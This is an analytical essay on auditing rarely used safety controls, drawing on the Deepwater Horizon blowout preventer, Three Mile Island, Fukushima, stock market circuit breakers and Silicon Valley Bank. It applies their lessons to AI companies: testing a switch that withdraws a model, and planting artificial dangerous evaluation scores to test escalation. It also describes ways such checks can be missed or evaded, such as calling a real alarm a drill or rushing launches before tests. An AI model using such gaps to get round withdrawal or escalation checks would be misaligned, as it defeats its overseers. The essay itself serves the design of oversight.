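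Auditors expect more than disclosure for some dormant controls. A company may go for years without having to restore its data from a backup, yet Welsh lists failure to test backups periodically as one reason for modifying an opinion. A company can also test a 24-hour escalation rule, by planting a fake case in the analyst's queue and timing how long it takes to reach the chief executive. The auditor could then report the test and would need to disclose only what it didn't cover.

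## The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer and the limits of periodic tests

Regular tests give auditors something to examine when a control has never been needed. But a control can pass repeated tests despite a serious fault, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well and exploded, killing 11 people. The crew had run weekly tests on the rig's blowout preventer, the device that should have closed the well.

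### How the preventer works

A blowout preventer is a stack of seals and cutters on top of a well on the seabed. The drillpipe, the long steel pipe that turns the drill bit, runs through its middle. If oil or gas starts to push up the well, the crew can close rubber seals around the pipe. As a last resort, they can close the blind shear ram, which cuts the pipe and then seals the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares the ram to massive metal scissors.

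The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, studied why the blowout preventer failed. CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) explains that the crew operated the preventer with buttons on the rig, which sent signals down armoured cables. Because an explosion could cut the cables, the preventer also had an automatic "deadman" function. Once the crew had armed it, the deadman would close the blind shear ram on battery power if three things happened together: power and signals from the rig stopped, the preventer's two control pods lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig failed.

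The design was redundant, so any one of four computers should have been able to close the ram. The blue and yellow pods each contained two of these computers, and each computer had its own 9-volt battery. To close the ram, a pod had to open a valve with an electromagnet made of two coils. Each computer controlled one coil, and either coil could open the valve alone. The two computers in a pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the coils.

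### Faults in both pods

The CSB counted two cases of faulty wiring and two battery failures. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The investigators believe this made the pod behave as though it had lost contact with the rig, so it ran on its 27-volt battery while it waited for the hydraulic pressure to fall. By April 20 the battery was flat and the pod could not open its valve. Nobody tested when or how the wires got into that state, so the link between the wiring and the flat battery is an inference.

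In the yellow pod, the valve's two coils were miswired, so their magnetic fields cancelled each other out and the valve stayed shut when both were on. Another fault probably kept the pod working. One of its 9-volt batteries failed in later tests at about 21°C, and batteries perform worse in the cold water near the seabed. If that battery was too weak on April 20, only one computer sent its command, and its coil opened the valve unopposed. A technician who replaced the weak battery without checking the valve would have disabled the only working pod.

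CSB therefore concludes that the deadman probably closed the ram partway that night. JPT, an oil industry magazine, reports that the agency could not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. In the rival account, the valve stayed shut on April 20 and the ram first closed on April 22, when a remotely operated vehicle set off a separate emergency function. An auditor does not need to settle this, because on either account both pods had serious faults before the blowout that nobody on the rig had found.

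### Why the weekly tests passed

The blind shear ram closed at low pressure when there was no pipe in the preventer and at high pressure when it had to cut pipe. A different valve controlled each mode. The weekly tests that US rules required could use the low-pressure valve, while the deadman used the high-pressure one. The rules did not require anyone to test the high-pressure valve or the deadman, so the crew could close the ram every week and truthfully record a pass without ever using the faulty high-pressure valve.

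Cameron, which made the preventer, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had instructions for checking a rebuilt valve by powering its two coils together. The miswired valve would have stayed shut in that test, though it would have passed if a tester had powered each coil only on its own. The CSB found emails suggesting that someone had rebuilt the valve on the rig, but no record that anyone ran the check.

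The batteries had no monitoring. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned of this weakness in deadman systems generally: "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed."

Even the forensic tests after the accident were easy to misread. The yellow pod completed the deadman sequence all three times investigators tried it, although the ram closed late on the first attempt. The weak battery had apparently died partway through, which left one coil free to open the valve. The investigators also misunderstood their equipment, powering both coils when they thought they were powering one, and vice versa. Early battery checks were misleading too, because a failing battery can recover some voltage while nothing is drawing current from it.

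Regular use also does not guarantee that a fault will be noticed. Another valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring error, and the crew relied on it in ordinary drilling. The rig's daily reports contain no record of a problem with it.

After the accident, a new industry standard recommended testing the whole deadman by cutting off the preventer's power and hydraulic supply. The preventer passes if the ram closes, but one healthy pod is enough to close it, so the CSB warned in 2014 that a preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's faults could still pass. Suppose each pod has a 2% chance per year of developing a hidden fault that disables it. If the crew always tests the pods together, then after ten years of clean results there is about a 31% chance that one pod has failed. If the crew tests them separately each year and repairs any faults, that chance never rises above about 4%.

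Cameron's factory test was better because it tested each computer separately and also checked that the deadman did not fire when only some of its conditions were present. In one run, the tester cut the power and signals, waited 30 seconds to see that nothing happened, and then cut the hydraulic pressure. In another, the tester reversed the order. According to CSB, the blue pod's faulty wiring would have made the deadman fire too early during this test, and the tester would have noticed.

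In the weeks before the blowout, Transocean also paid for an independent assessment of the rig's condition, including its well control equipment. The assessors' recommendations included applying protective paint, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying two of the preventer's rubber seals. An assessor can do this kind of inspection properly without learning whether the emergency system works.

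### The bent pipe

The ram might have failed even if both pods had worked perfectly, because the pipe was in the wrong place. At about 9:47 p.m., two minutes before the first explosion, the crew closed a seal around the pipe and stopped the flow from the well. Pressure then built up inside the pipe, while the pressure outside it, above the seal, kept falling. No pipe is perfectly straight, so one side of its wall is slightly longer than the other. High pressure inside pushes harder on the longer side because it has a larger area, and enough pressure bends the pipe.

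In the CSB's reconstruction, the pipe bent so far that part of it was beyond the blades' reach. The emergency ram squeezed and punctured the pipe but could not close fully. Oil flowed through the hole, restarting a leak that the crew had stopped minutes earlier.

The weekly test could not have revealed this. Crews test the ram on an empty hole because cutting pipe can damage it, and they rely on factory tests and the manufacturer's figures for its cutting power. JPT reports that the industry had no standard test for a blind shear ram.

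A design-only test would have found a different weakness. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which was too strong for the blind shear ram to cut reliably, according to the manufacturer's latest figures. At least one senior supervisor knew this. The crew's workaround was to cut the pipe with a more powerful ram before sealing the well with the blind shear ram, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do both. The weakness made no difference on April 20, because the pipe in the preventer was 5½ inches wide. An auditor could have discovered it in an afternoon by comparing the pipe sizes, the manufacturer's figures and the deadman's program.

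### How long a hidden fault lasts

Engineers have a simple way to estimate how much protection a periodic test gives. Suppose hidden faults arise in a control at a rate of *r* per year, and a full test every *T* years finds and fixes them. If *rT* is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault arises between one test and the next. The fault could arise at any point in that interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it, or *T*/2. The control is therefore out of action for about *rT* × *T*/2 years in every *T* years. Dividing by *T* gives the average unavailability:

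*rT*/2

This is also the chance that the control will fail when needed, provided the need is equally likely to arise at any time.

Now suppose that the regular test has a coverage of only *C*, and the remaining faults come to light only in a thorough overhaul every *L* years. The faults the test can reveal contribute *rCT*/2, and the others contribute *r*(1 − *C*)*L*/2. Together they give:

*r*[*CT* + (1 − *C*)*L*]/2

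A control that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average has *r* = 0.02. With a perfect test every year, its average unavailability is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%. If the yearly test finds only 60% of faults and the overhaul comes every ten years, its average unavailability rises to 0.02 × (0.6 + 4)/2, or 4.6%. The faults that the yearly test misses account for 4 of those 4.6 percentage points.

Testing more often may therefore achieve very little. If the crew runs the same incomplete test every month, average unavailability falls only from 4.6% to about 4.1%. Keeping the yearly schedule but improving the test so that it finds 90% of faults lowers average unavailability to 1.9%. The average also doesn't show that the chance of the control being broken rises steadily, to about 9% shortly before the overhaul.

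The CSB's report cites an example from the BP refinery in Texas City, which exploded in 2005. An alarm should have warned the operator that a tank was too full. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing up its float with a metal rod. The alarm sounded in these tests, but the float had a defect that probably stopped it from working properly in liquid. Testing with the rod more often would not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's recommended method, raising the liquid level, would have tested the float as well as the alarm.

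*C* is hard to know. An auditor can estimate it by having someone plant harmless faults and counting how many the usual test finds. If it finds 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true coverage could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would put average unavailability in the example above between 2.7% and 6.8%. People can also plant only the faults they have thought of, and nobody would have thought to include a pressure-bent pipe for the Deepwater Horizon.

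The formula also assumes that the control works at the start of each interval. If a bad repair disables it on the first day, it will not work for the whole interval, however low the normal fault rate is. The miswired valve may well have been such a case, since someone had probably rebuilt it on the rig. A control therefore needs a full test after every repair or change, even if no periodic test is due.

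### What a run of clean tests proves

An auditor may have no idea of the fault rate and only a short list of successful tests. Suppose the control has the same chance *p* of failing each time and the tests are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

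*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a failure | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Four clean quarterly tests alone can't rule out that a control fails about half the time. Such a high failure rate isn't necessarily likely, and evidence about the control's design may give good reason to expect a lower one.

The 1% row is relevant to oil wells because a Norwegian industry guideline requires certain preventer functions, such as sealing around the pipe, to fail less than once in 100 attempts. Showing this by testing alone would take 299 tests without a failure, or nearly six years of weekly testing. The guideline sets no figure for cutting the pipe. Each real cut can damage the ram, so a crew could never run that many cutting tests on one device. The Deepwater Horizon's ram did cut a 6⅝-inch pipe in June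 2003, but CSB notes that this success does not make it reliable. By the formula, one success gives an upper bound of 95% on the ram's probability of failure.

### Two lessons from nuclear plants

Testing can also leave a control disabled. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the main flow of water to the steam generators stopped and the emergency pumps started as they should, but closed valves blocked the water. An operator noticed eight minutes later. A maintenance tag on the control panel was covering the indicator light for one of the valves. Staff had closed the valves two days before to test the pumps and may have forgotten to reopen them, although investigators could not rule out a later mistake.

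This limits what frequent testing can achieve. If one test in 100 leaves the control switched off until the next test, its average unavailability can't fall below about 1%, even with daily tests. Time out of service for testing also adds to unavailability. Suppose each test takes the control out of service for eight hours, and *r* is again 0.02. Monthly tests would leave it unavailable about 1.2% of the time, slightly worse than yearly tests at 1.1%. The best interval would be between three and four months, with the control unavailable 0.6% of the time.

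At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, staff did not know what a working isolation condenser looked like. The condenser in Unit 1 cooled the reactor by passing its steam through tanks of water. None of the operators on shift had seen it in actual use before that day. After the tsunami cut power to the instruments, staff looked for steam leaving the building. A condenser at full power gives off a large, roaring plume, but they saw only a little steam. The site's managers believed for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor when it had largely stopped.

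Sounds can be just as hard to interpret. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, judged in a later analysis that a reactor's safety relief valves sound different depending on which of their two functions opens them. A live test therefore lets staff see and hear a control working before they have to recognise it in an emergency, a benefit that the formulas don't include.

### Testing the switch that withdraws an AI model

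Most AI companies would want a technical switch that withdraws a model from customers. The switch suits this kind of testing fairly well because it is mostly machinery and staff can operate it at any time. Suppose a company offers a model through its own app, a connection for software developers and two cloud partners, and has a backup switch in case the main one fails. A full test would cover the following.

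| Part of the withdrawal | What a full test checks | How a partial test can miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Requests from outside fail on every route | Staff try only the company's own app |
| Work in progress | Conversations, queued jobs and agents' tasks stop | An agent that started an hour ago keeps working |
| Cloud partners | Each partner's copy stops | The partner only confirms that it received the message |
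| Customised versions | Versions that customers have trained further also stop | They run under other names, so the switch skips them |
| Server restarts | The model stays off afterwards | The test ends before any server restarts |
| Backup switch | It works by itself | Staff press both switches together |

The easiest test is to switch off a copy of the model that no customers use. Like closing the ram on an empty hole, this shows that the command works but leaves out the traffic, partners and half-finished tasks that make a real withdrawal difficult. The auditor should also check, as Cameron did for the deadman, that the switch doesn't act on a false alarm, because engineers will be tempted to disconnect a switch that sometimes withdraws a model for no reason.

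Testers could confirm the withdrawal from outside by sending requests through every route at set intervals and recording when the last answer arrives. They should also know exactly which error messages mean that the model is off, because others mean only that it is busy, and an inexperienced engineer at 3 a.m. could confuse them.

As an invented example, suppose the switch develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, a monthly partial test finds half of such faults, and a yearly full test finds the rest. Average unavailability is then 0.2 × (0.5/12 + 0.5)/2, or about 5.4%. AI companies change their products constantly, and most faults will probably arise when someone adds a route or renames a model. If four-fifths of the faults arise this way and an immediate test after each change catches them all, average unavailability falls to about 1.1%. For most companies, testing after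 each change would be a better use of effort than scheduling more periodic tests.

A full test could do harm, though. An agent might stop after taking money out of one account and before paying it into another. A clinic could lose a tool on a busy morning. Customers may move automatically to an older model with weaker safeguards, and when the newer one returns, they may all reconnect at once and overload it. The company's own engineers may depend on the model to diagnose the problem the test has caused. Staff may also turn off an automatic trigger for the test and forget to turn it back on.

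The company can manage most of these risks by starting with 1% of traffic, testing one route at a time, warning customers whose work can't safely stop, and having a second person check every setting afterwards. But with these precautions, the test covers less. For instance, testing the routes on different days won't show whether the switch can handle all of them at once.

Companies also retire old models fairly often, and each retirement is a chance to run a nearly full test with little disruption, because most customers have already moved elsewhere. Instead of shutting the model down gradually, staff can use the emergency switch and time how long the last routes take to close. The test is easier than a real emergency because partners will have had months to prepare, but the company could at least avoid telling them the exact hour.

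### Where the arithmetic fails

These formulas work best for parts that wear out at a steady rate, and much less well when applied to the person who has to decide to press the switch.

CSB estimates from a computer model that oil and gas began to enter the Macondo well at about 8:51 p.m. There were strong signs of the flow by 9:09, but the crew did not close the first seal until about 9:43, some 52 minutes after the flow began. Somebody pressed the emergency disconnect button between 9:52 and 9:56, after the explosions, and nothing happened. The Norwegian guideline measures a preventer's reliability from the moment a person pushes the button. CSB points out that it is hard to expect a failure rate below one in 100 once the human response is included. OpenAI's 35-second figure for a halt likewise leaves out the time someone takes to decide on it.

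Decisions by the same person are not independent draws. If a chief executive passes ten drills on ten quiet afternoons, the results are largely one observation repeated ten times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she would refuse to withdraw the company's best-selling model on launch day, but she would press the switch in any drill because nothing is at stake. After 59 clean drills, the formula gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance of failure, but the chance that she would refuse on launch day is still 50%.

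People's failure rates also change. Staff may get faster with practice, or start to assume that every alarm is another drill. When an experienced manager leaves, her record of successful tests doesn't show how well her replacement will perform.

The formulas also treat the timing of an emergency as unrelated to the state of the control. On the Deepwater Horizon, the explosions probably destroyed the connections the crew needed, and the pressure that built up when they closed the well probably bent the pipe. An AI company is most likely to need its switch during a security breach, when engineers may have locked the accounts that operate it, or during a surge in use, when the systems are slow.

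An auditor should therefore assess the machinery separately from the decision to press the switch. If the switch has stopped every route in 12 full tests, the auditor can report the upper bound of 22% and list the faults that the tests would have missed. For the decision, instead of a percentage, the auditor should report who took part in each drill, whether they knew it was a drill, and what consequences they would have faced for pressing the switch.

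## Stock market circuit breakers and simulated triggers

If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close, a computer automatically sends a message that stops trading on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes. Exchanges and brokers practise using this market-wide circuit breaker several times a year with artificial messages. Falling share prices triggered it four times in ten days in March 2020, so an auditor can compare the practice with real halts, which is rarely possible for a control like this.

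### A threshold that drifted

The breaker has three levels. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each of these levels can halt the market only once a day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 23% on October 19, 1987. The next day, several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, amid rumours that some clearing houses had failed. According to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a presidential task force argued that planned halts would be far better than improvised ones. Under the 1988 rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

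At the time, those were falls of 12% and 19%. Officials expected to review the thresholds every quarter, but the exchanges did not change them for more than eight years, while share prices rose. By July 1996, 250 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but rising prices soon made those too low as well. When the breaker first halted trading, on October 27, 1997, the Dow was down 4.54%. It had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Every firm that the SEC's staff interviewed thought the threshold was too low. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the second threshold, which closed the market half an hour early.

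Monthly practice halts would not have revealed this fault, because the halt mechanism worked but its threshold was out of date. A threshold for an AI model can become outdated in a similar way. If a developer gives its models better tools during testing, a score of 60 represents a less capable model than it did a year earlier. An auditor can check for this by having staff retest an old model and compare the new score with the original.

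In 1998, the exchanges switched to percentage levels of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. Regulators approved the current, lower levels in 2012.

### The Saturday tests

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of the exchanges and trading firms, describes how a halt works. Central data processors collect prices from all the exchanges. Each morning, one of them calculates the three trigger levels, and from 9:30 it compares them with the S&P 500 every second. If the index falls to one of those levels, the processor announces a breach. The exchanges then send a halt message for each stock they list and, 15 minutes later, a message to resume.

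In a test, firms receive these messages without a real market fall. MIAX's *2026 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, April 11, 2026* (2026), a notice from a group of exchanges, lists four Saturday tests for the year. Only the September test includes the 20% level. The date and hours of each test are public. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), a notice to members of the New York Stock Exchange, gives the April test's hours as 8:30 a.m. to noon.

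The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the New York exchange's breaker rules permanent, sets out who must take part. The exchange has to join every industry-wide test. Brokers that it designates for mandatory testing have to join at least one a year. Afterwards, each of these brokers must attest that it is able to do four things, or has attempted to:

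- process the halt messages;
- process the messages to resume;
- process the related market data;
- send orders after a 7% or 13% halt as it normally would.

A broker that tried and failed can truthfully sign the form because it includes the words "or has attempted to". The broker should report which messages it couldn't process, so a signed form shows that it took part and disclosed its failures, not that its systems worked. MIAX counts the same four things as a successful test and reviews the results the following Monday. An auditor should check which failures brokers reported and whether they fixed them before the next test, instead of counting signatures.

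In 2019, the exchanges found two serious faults while preparing to practise, for the first time, reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They planned to reopen in different ways, and a data processor would have rejected the official closing prices after a halt that lasted the rest of the day. They had fixed both problems by the end of March 2020. Since the 20% level had never been triggered, they might otherwise have discovered the faults during a crash. An auditor should ask for the planning notes as well as the test results, because preparing for a test can expose faults before it is run.

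### What the real halts revealed

On March 9, 12 and 16, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, triggering a trading halt each time. On March 16 the fall took one second, before most of the index's stocks had begun trading on their main exchange. A fourth halt came on March 18 at 12:56 p.m. In all four cases, the exchanges promptly halted trading in all of the more than 9,000 stocks. This is strong evidence that the main part of the control operated effectively.

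The faults were in the connected markets. Options exchanges must also halt trading when stock exchanges do, but they executed about 5,000 trades after the halts began and then cancelled them. Nasdaq's options markets, which accounted for about 4,800 of these trades, have since changed their systems to remove the delay.

CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Testing whether firms can process a halt message won't reveal a delay at an exchange that never receives it. The New York exchange had opened the call before each halt because it could see the market falling. If the market had fallen suddenly, CME's staff might not have been on the call yet, and the delay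 could have been longer.

CME also had a rule that stopped futures prices from falling more than 5% overnight. On the three mornings when the halt came soon after the opening, futures were stuck at that limit, so traders couldn't tell whether stocks were about to open 7% down. CME widened the limit to 7% that October. An auditor could have found this mismatch before the crash by reading the two rules side by side.

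The Working Group found that stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, and suggested that experience with the earlier halts was one reason. Despite years of Saturday tests, trading firms had at first been unsure about differences between exchanges, such as when they could enter or cancel orders during a halt.

The four halts showed that the exchanges could stop trading, but did not settle whether stopping it achieved its purpose. The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed trading. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive, because share prices normally swing most just after the opening and three of the halts came too early for a comparison with trading beforehand. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings grew immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, including purchases of the hardest-hit stocks.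 It concluded that the halts help to stabilise the market.

Under the 2022 rules, the exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the circuit breaker whenever the market falls more than 5%. A similar review requirement at an AI company would give an auditor records of near misses, much as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds would.

### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

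On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, which halted trading for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in seven minutes as investors tried to sell before the market closed, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The same thing happened on January 7, when trading lasted only 14 minutes in total, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

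Both times, the breaker stopped trading at the levels in the rule, and it would presumably have passed a Saturday test with an artificial message. Analysts blamed the design, because the thresholds were low and only two percentage points apart. The American breaker of 1997 had a similar weakness, with thresholds of about 4.5% and 7% and an early close at the second. The SEC's staff had warned in 1998 that fear of an early close may have sped up the selling.

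### Whether a nearby threshold speeds up selling

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes what economists call the magnet effect, the idea that a circuit breaker's existence can help to trigger it.

Suppose a shareholder needs to sell soon and expects to get 3% less if the market closes before she sells. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of a close, waiting costs her 0.15% on average, and she may well wait for a better price. If she thinks the chance is 60%, waiting costs her 1.8%, so she sells now. Other people make the same calculation, and their sales push the price down, which makes a close even more likely. When trading is halted after a 5% fall and the market closes after a 7% fall, trading resumes with prices already near the second threshold.

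*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which price swings grow sharply as the market nears the threshold, and reports that trading data support it. The price falls on the day trading halted in October 1997 also fit the model. Large American stocks fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between that halt and the early close. Nearly all the firms that the SEC's staff interviewed said that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. But the staff noted that one event can't prove the effect, because prices were already falling fast and might have fallen just as quickly without a breaker.

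Evidence from Chinese index futures is mixed. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that as a halt came closer, price falls did not become more likely and volatility stayed stable, but sudden price jumps did become more likely.

The largest study to find no magnet effect is *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, which covers 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the limit. The Working Group also found no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% levels in the US. On March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% before turning around, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%.

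These findings may be compatible. The European interruptions and the first two American levels make sellers wait only briefly, while the second thresholds in China in 2016 and the US in 1997 stopped trading for the rest of the day. Sellers have more reason to rush to trade before a halt when it will last longer. That would explain most of the evidence, but there have been very few market-wide halts, and nobody has data on how American traders would behave as a 20% fall approached.

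An open-ended halt at an AI company could have a similar effect. A team that expects next week's tests to halt its project has a reason to release the current version, or start a long training run, this week. An auditor can check for this by comparing the dates of launches and large computing jobs with the testing schedule. If five of the last six launches came in the week before a major test, the company should explain why.

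The auditor can also apply the rule to past data, which takes little effort. The Working Group found that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below its previous close only 16 times since 1962, so the present threshold should seldom stop trading unnecessarily. At an AI company, the auditor would check the results of every model from the past three years and count how many would have triggered the halt. If none would have, even among models that worried the staff, the threshold is probably too high.

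### What an artificial message leaves out

Simulated triggers are good at finding broken connections and slow systems, but they reveal much less about how people behave. Participants in a Saturday test have known the date for months and have their best technicians at their desks. No one can lose money, so the rush to sell in China could not have appeared in a test.

The test message is also clear and arrives on time, whereas information in a real crash may be late or incomplete. In October 1987, heavy trading delayed price reports, and traders often didn't know the latest price. On 16 March 2020, trading halted before most stocks had a proper opening price. Staff who have practised only with clear, punctual messages may hesitate when the real one is late or contradicts another source.

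The most serious limitation for an AI company is that nobody has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the message already says so. In the stock market, that judgement is simple arithmetic, but at OpenAI somebody has to decide whether a model's targets were "hardened" and whether there were "many" of them.

### Planting a dangerous test result

At the AI company in the earlier example, staff have 48 hours to tell the board about a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose this rule applies above a test score of 60, and no model has scored that high. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the auditor enters an artificial score of 74 for a model in training, with one engineer's help, and watches what happens.

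| Hours since the score appeared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | An evaluator notices the score and suspects a software fault |
| 25 | She has checked the software and tells her team leader |
| 53 | The team leader tells the head of safety |
| 71 | The head of safety contacts the board's secretary |

The company missed its deadline by 23 hours. The longest delay, 28 hours, was with the team leader, so the auditor should ask what he was waiting for. The auditor should also check whether training continued throughout, and who could have seen the score in the first six hours but didn't react.

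The obvious flaw in this version is that a careful evaluator would run the test again, get a normal score and rightly drop the matter, since somebody had typed in the first score. To survive that check, the artificial result has to be based on actual answers. The auditor could have the engineer secretly connect the test to a stronger model that the company already keeps under strict protection. The evaluators would then see real answers, some of them muddled, and could repeat the test as often as they liked. This would test detection and judgement as well as escalation. If the company has no stronger model, experts could write the answers, although that is slow and, in biology, could produce dangerous text.

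The auditor should vary how clear the result is. A score of 74 is good for measuring speed, while a score of 61 is better for studying judgement if two related tests suggest the opposite result. There may be no correct decision in the second case, but the auditor can record who took part, which evidence they used and whether anybody proposed changing the threshold.

The pressure of a real halt is harder to recreate. Planting the result a few days before a launch helps, because staff then have to interrupt work they care about. But the auditor will have to end the test before the company cancels the launch, so the directors won't learn whether the company would cancel it, which is what they most want to know.

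### Announced and unannounced tests

The exchanges have good reason to announce their tests. A surprise halt on a weekday would stop real trading, and a surprise test on a Saturday would come when many firms had nobody at work. An announced test also gives people a reason to read the procedure and fix what is broken, as the exchanges did in 2019.

An unannounced test is much better than an announced one for finding out whether anyone is paying attention, and running both helps explain a delay. If the message reaches the board in 3 hours when staff expect it and 71 when they don't, the procedure is workable, but the company is failing to notice the result or take it seriously. If both take 71 hours, the procedure is probably too slow.

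The first surprise test is likely to be the most informative, because afterwards staff will know what a planted result looks like. The company can tell everyone that a test will happen in the next six months without giving the date. This is fairer to staff than complete secrecy and should also keep them a little more alert throughout the period. The auditor should report that staff were warned, because they may have responded faster than usual.

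Frequent surprise tests can lead staff to dismiss a real alarm. If a company plants four results a year and a real one occurs once in ten years, 40 of every 41 alarms will be tests. An employee who assumes that the latest alarm is another test will nearly always be right. The company therefore needs a rule that staff treat every alarm as real until somebody formally ends the test. The auditor should count it as a failure if anyone stops responding because they guessed that the alarm was a test.

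### Keeping tests and real alarms apart

Exchanges label their test data openly. In Cboe's *Test Plan* for a weekend rehearsal of its backup systems, every transaction carries Saturday's date, which helps distinguish it from weekday trades. An open label would give away an unannounced test, so an AI company needs a hidden label. The engineer could attach a random code to the artificial result and record the code in a sealed register that two people outside the team under test can open at any hour.

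These two controllers need to follow the alarm as it moves through the company and step in before it does any damage. They should agree in advance on the last permitted step, such as the call to the board's secretary. Beyond that point, somebody might alert the government, withdraw a model that hospitals use or, at a listed company, start a rumour that moves the share price. At least one board member should know about the test beforehand, but the chief executive need not if the auditor wants to see how she responds.

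Staff will want to call the controllers to ask whether an alarm is a test. If the controllers answer honestly, no surprise test will last more than a few minutes. It is better for them to always refuse to answer, even during real alarms, and to end a test only with a message that staff can verify, for example by calling back on a known number. Without that verification, an employee who wanted to avoid a halt could announce that a real alarm was a drill.

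If a real alarm arrives during a test, the controllers should end the test at once and tell everyone which result was artificial. Before each test, they should check that no real investigation is under way. The people who carry out halts should never be so busy with a drill that nobody is watching the other models.

After the test, the engineer has to remove the artificial score from every database and report it was copied to, and the controllers should confirm this by searching for its code. If a copy remains, someone may later cite it as evidence that the model was dangerous. It would be worse if an employee deleted a real score of 74 because they thought it was left over from the test, so nobody should delete a high score unless its code is in the register.

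## Silicon Valley Bank's emergency funding plan and risk limits

A planted test result shows how people in a company pass on a warning, but the exercise ends before anyone has to find money, break a contract or tell customers. On March 9, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies and their investors, found that it couldn't carry out the practical steps of its emergency funding plan in time, and it failed the next morning. In the previous year, the bank had breached several of its own risk limits and responded partly by changing the assumptions behind those limits.

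The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure that April. Its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks, with hindsight, and were judging their own institution as well as the bank. But they had full access to the supervisory record and criticised both institutions.

### The plan and the stress test

A bank lends or invests most of the money that customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Its contingency funding plan sets out where it would get cash if customers withdrew far more than usual, including what it would sell and who would lend to it. In an internal liquidity stress test, the bank's staff estimate how much cash would leave in a hypothetical bad month and compare that with the assets the bank could quickly turn into cash. If $50 billion would leave and the bank could raise $40 billion, the shortfall would be $10 billion.

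Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed to a run. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, report that its parent company's assets tripled in three years to $212 billion, and that the bank's ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

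In November 2021, examiners told the bank that its stress test was too gentle and that it had not sufficiently tested the funding sources in its emergency plan. The bank designed a new test. From July 2022, a federal rule required it to hold enough liquid assets to get through the first 30 days of its own stress scenario, which it repeatedly failed to do.

### Changing the assumptions

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, puts the shortfall at roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August 2022, and $23 billion over 90 days at the end of September. Management called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank owned enough bonds but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash within a month. Supervisors accepted this description. It described the problem the bank would have in March 2023 fairly accurately, but it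 made the breach sound like a technicality. The review concludes that the bank was breaking the federal rule and that supervisors should have ordered it to act immediately.

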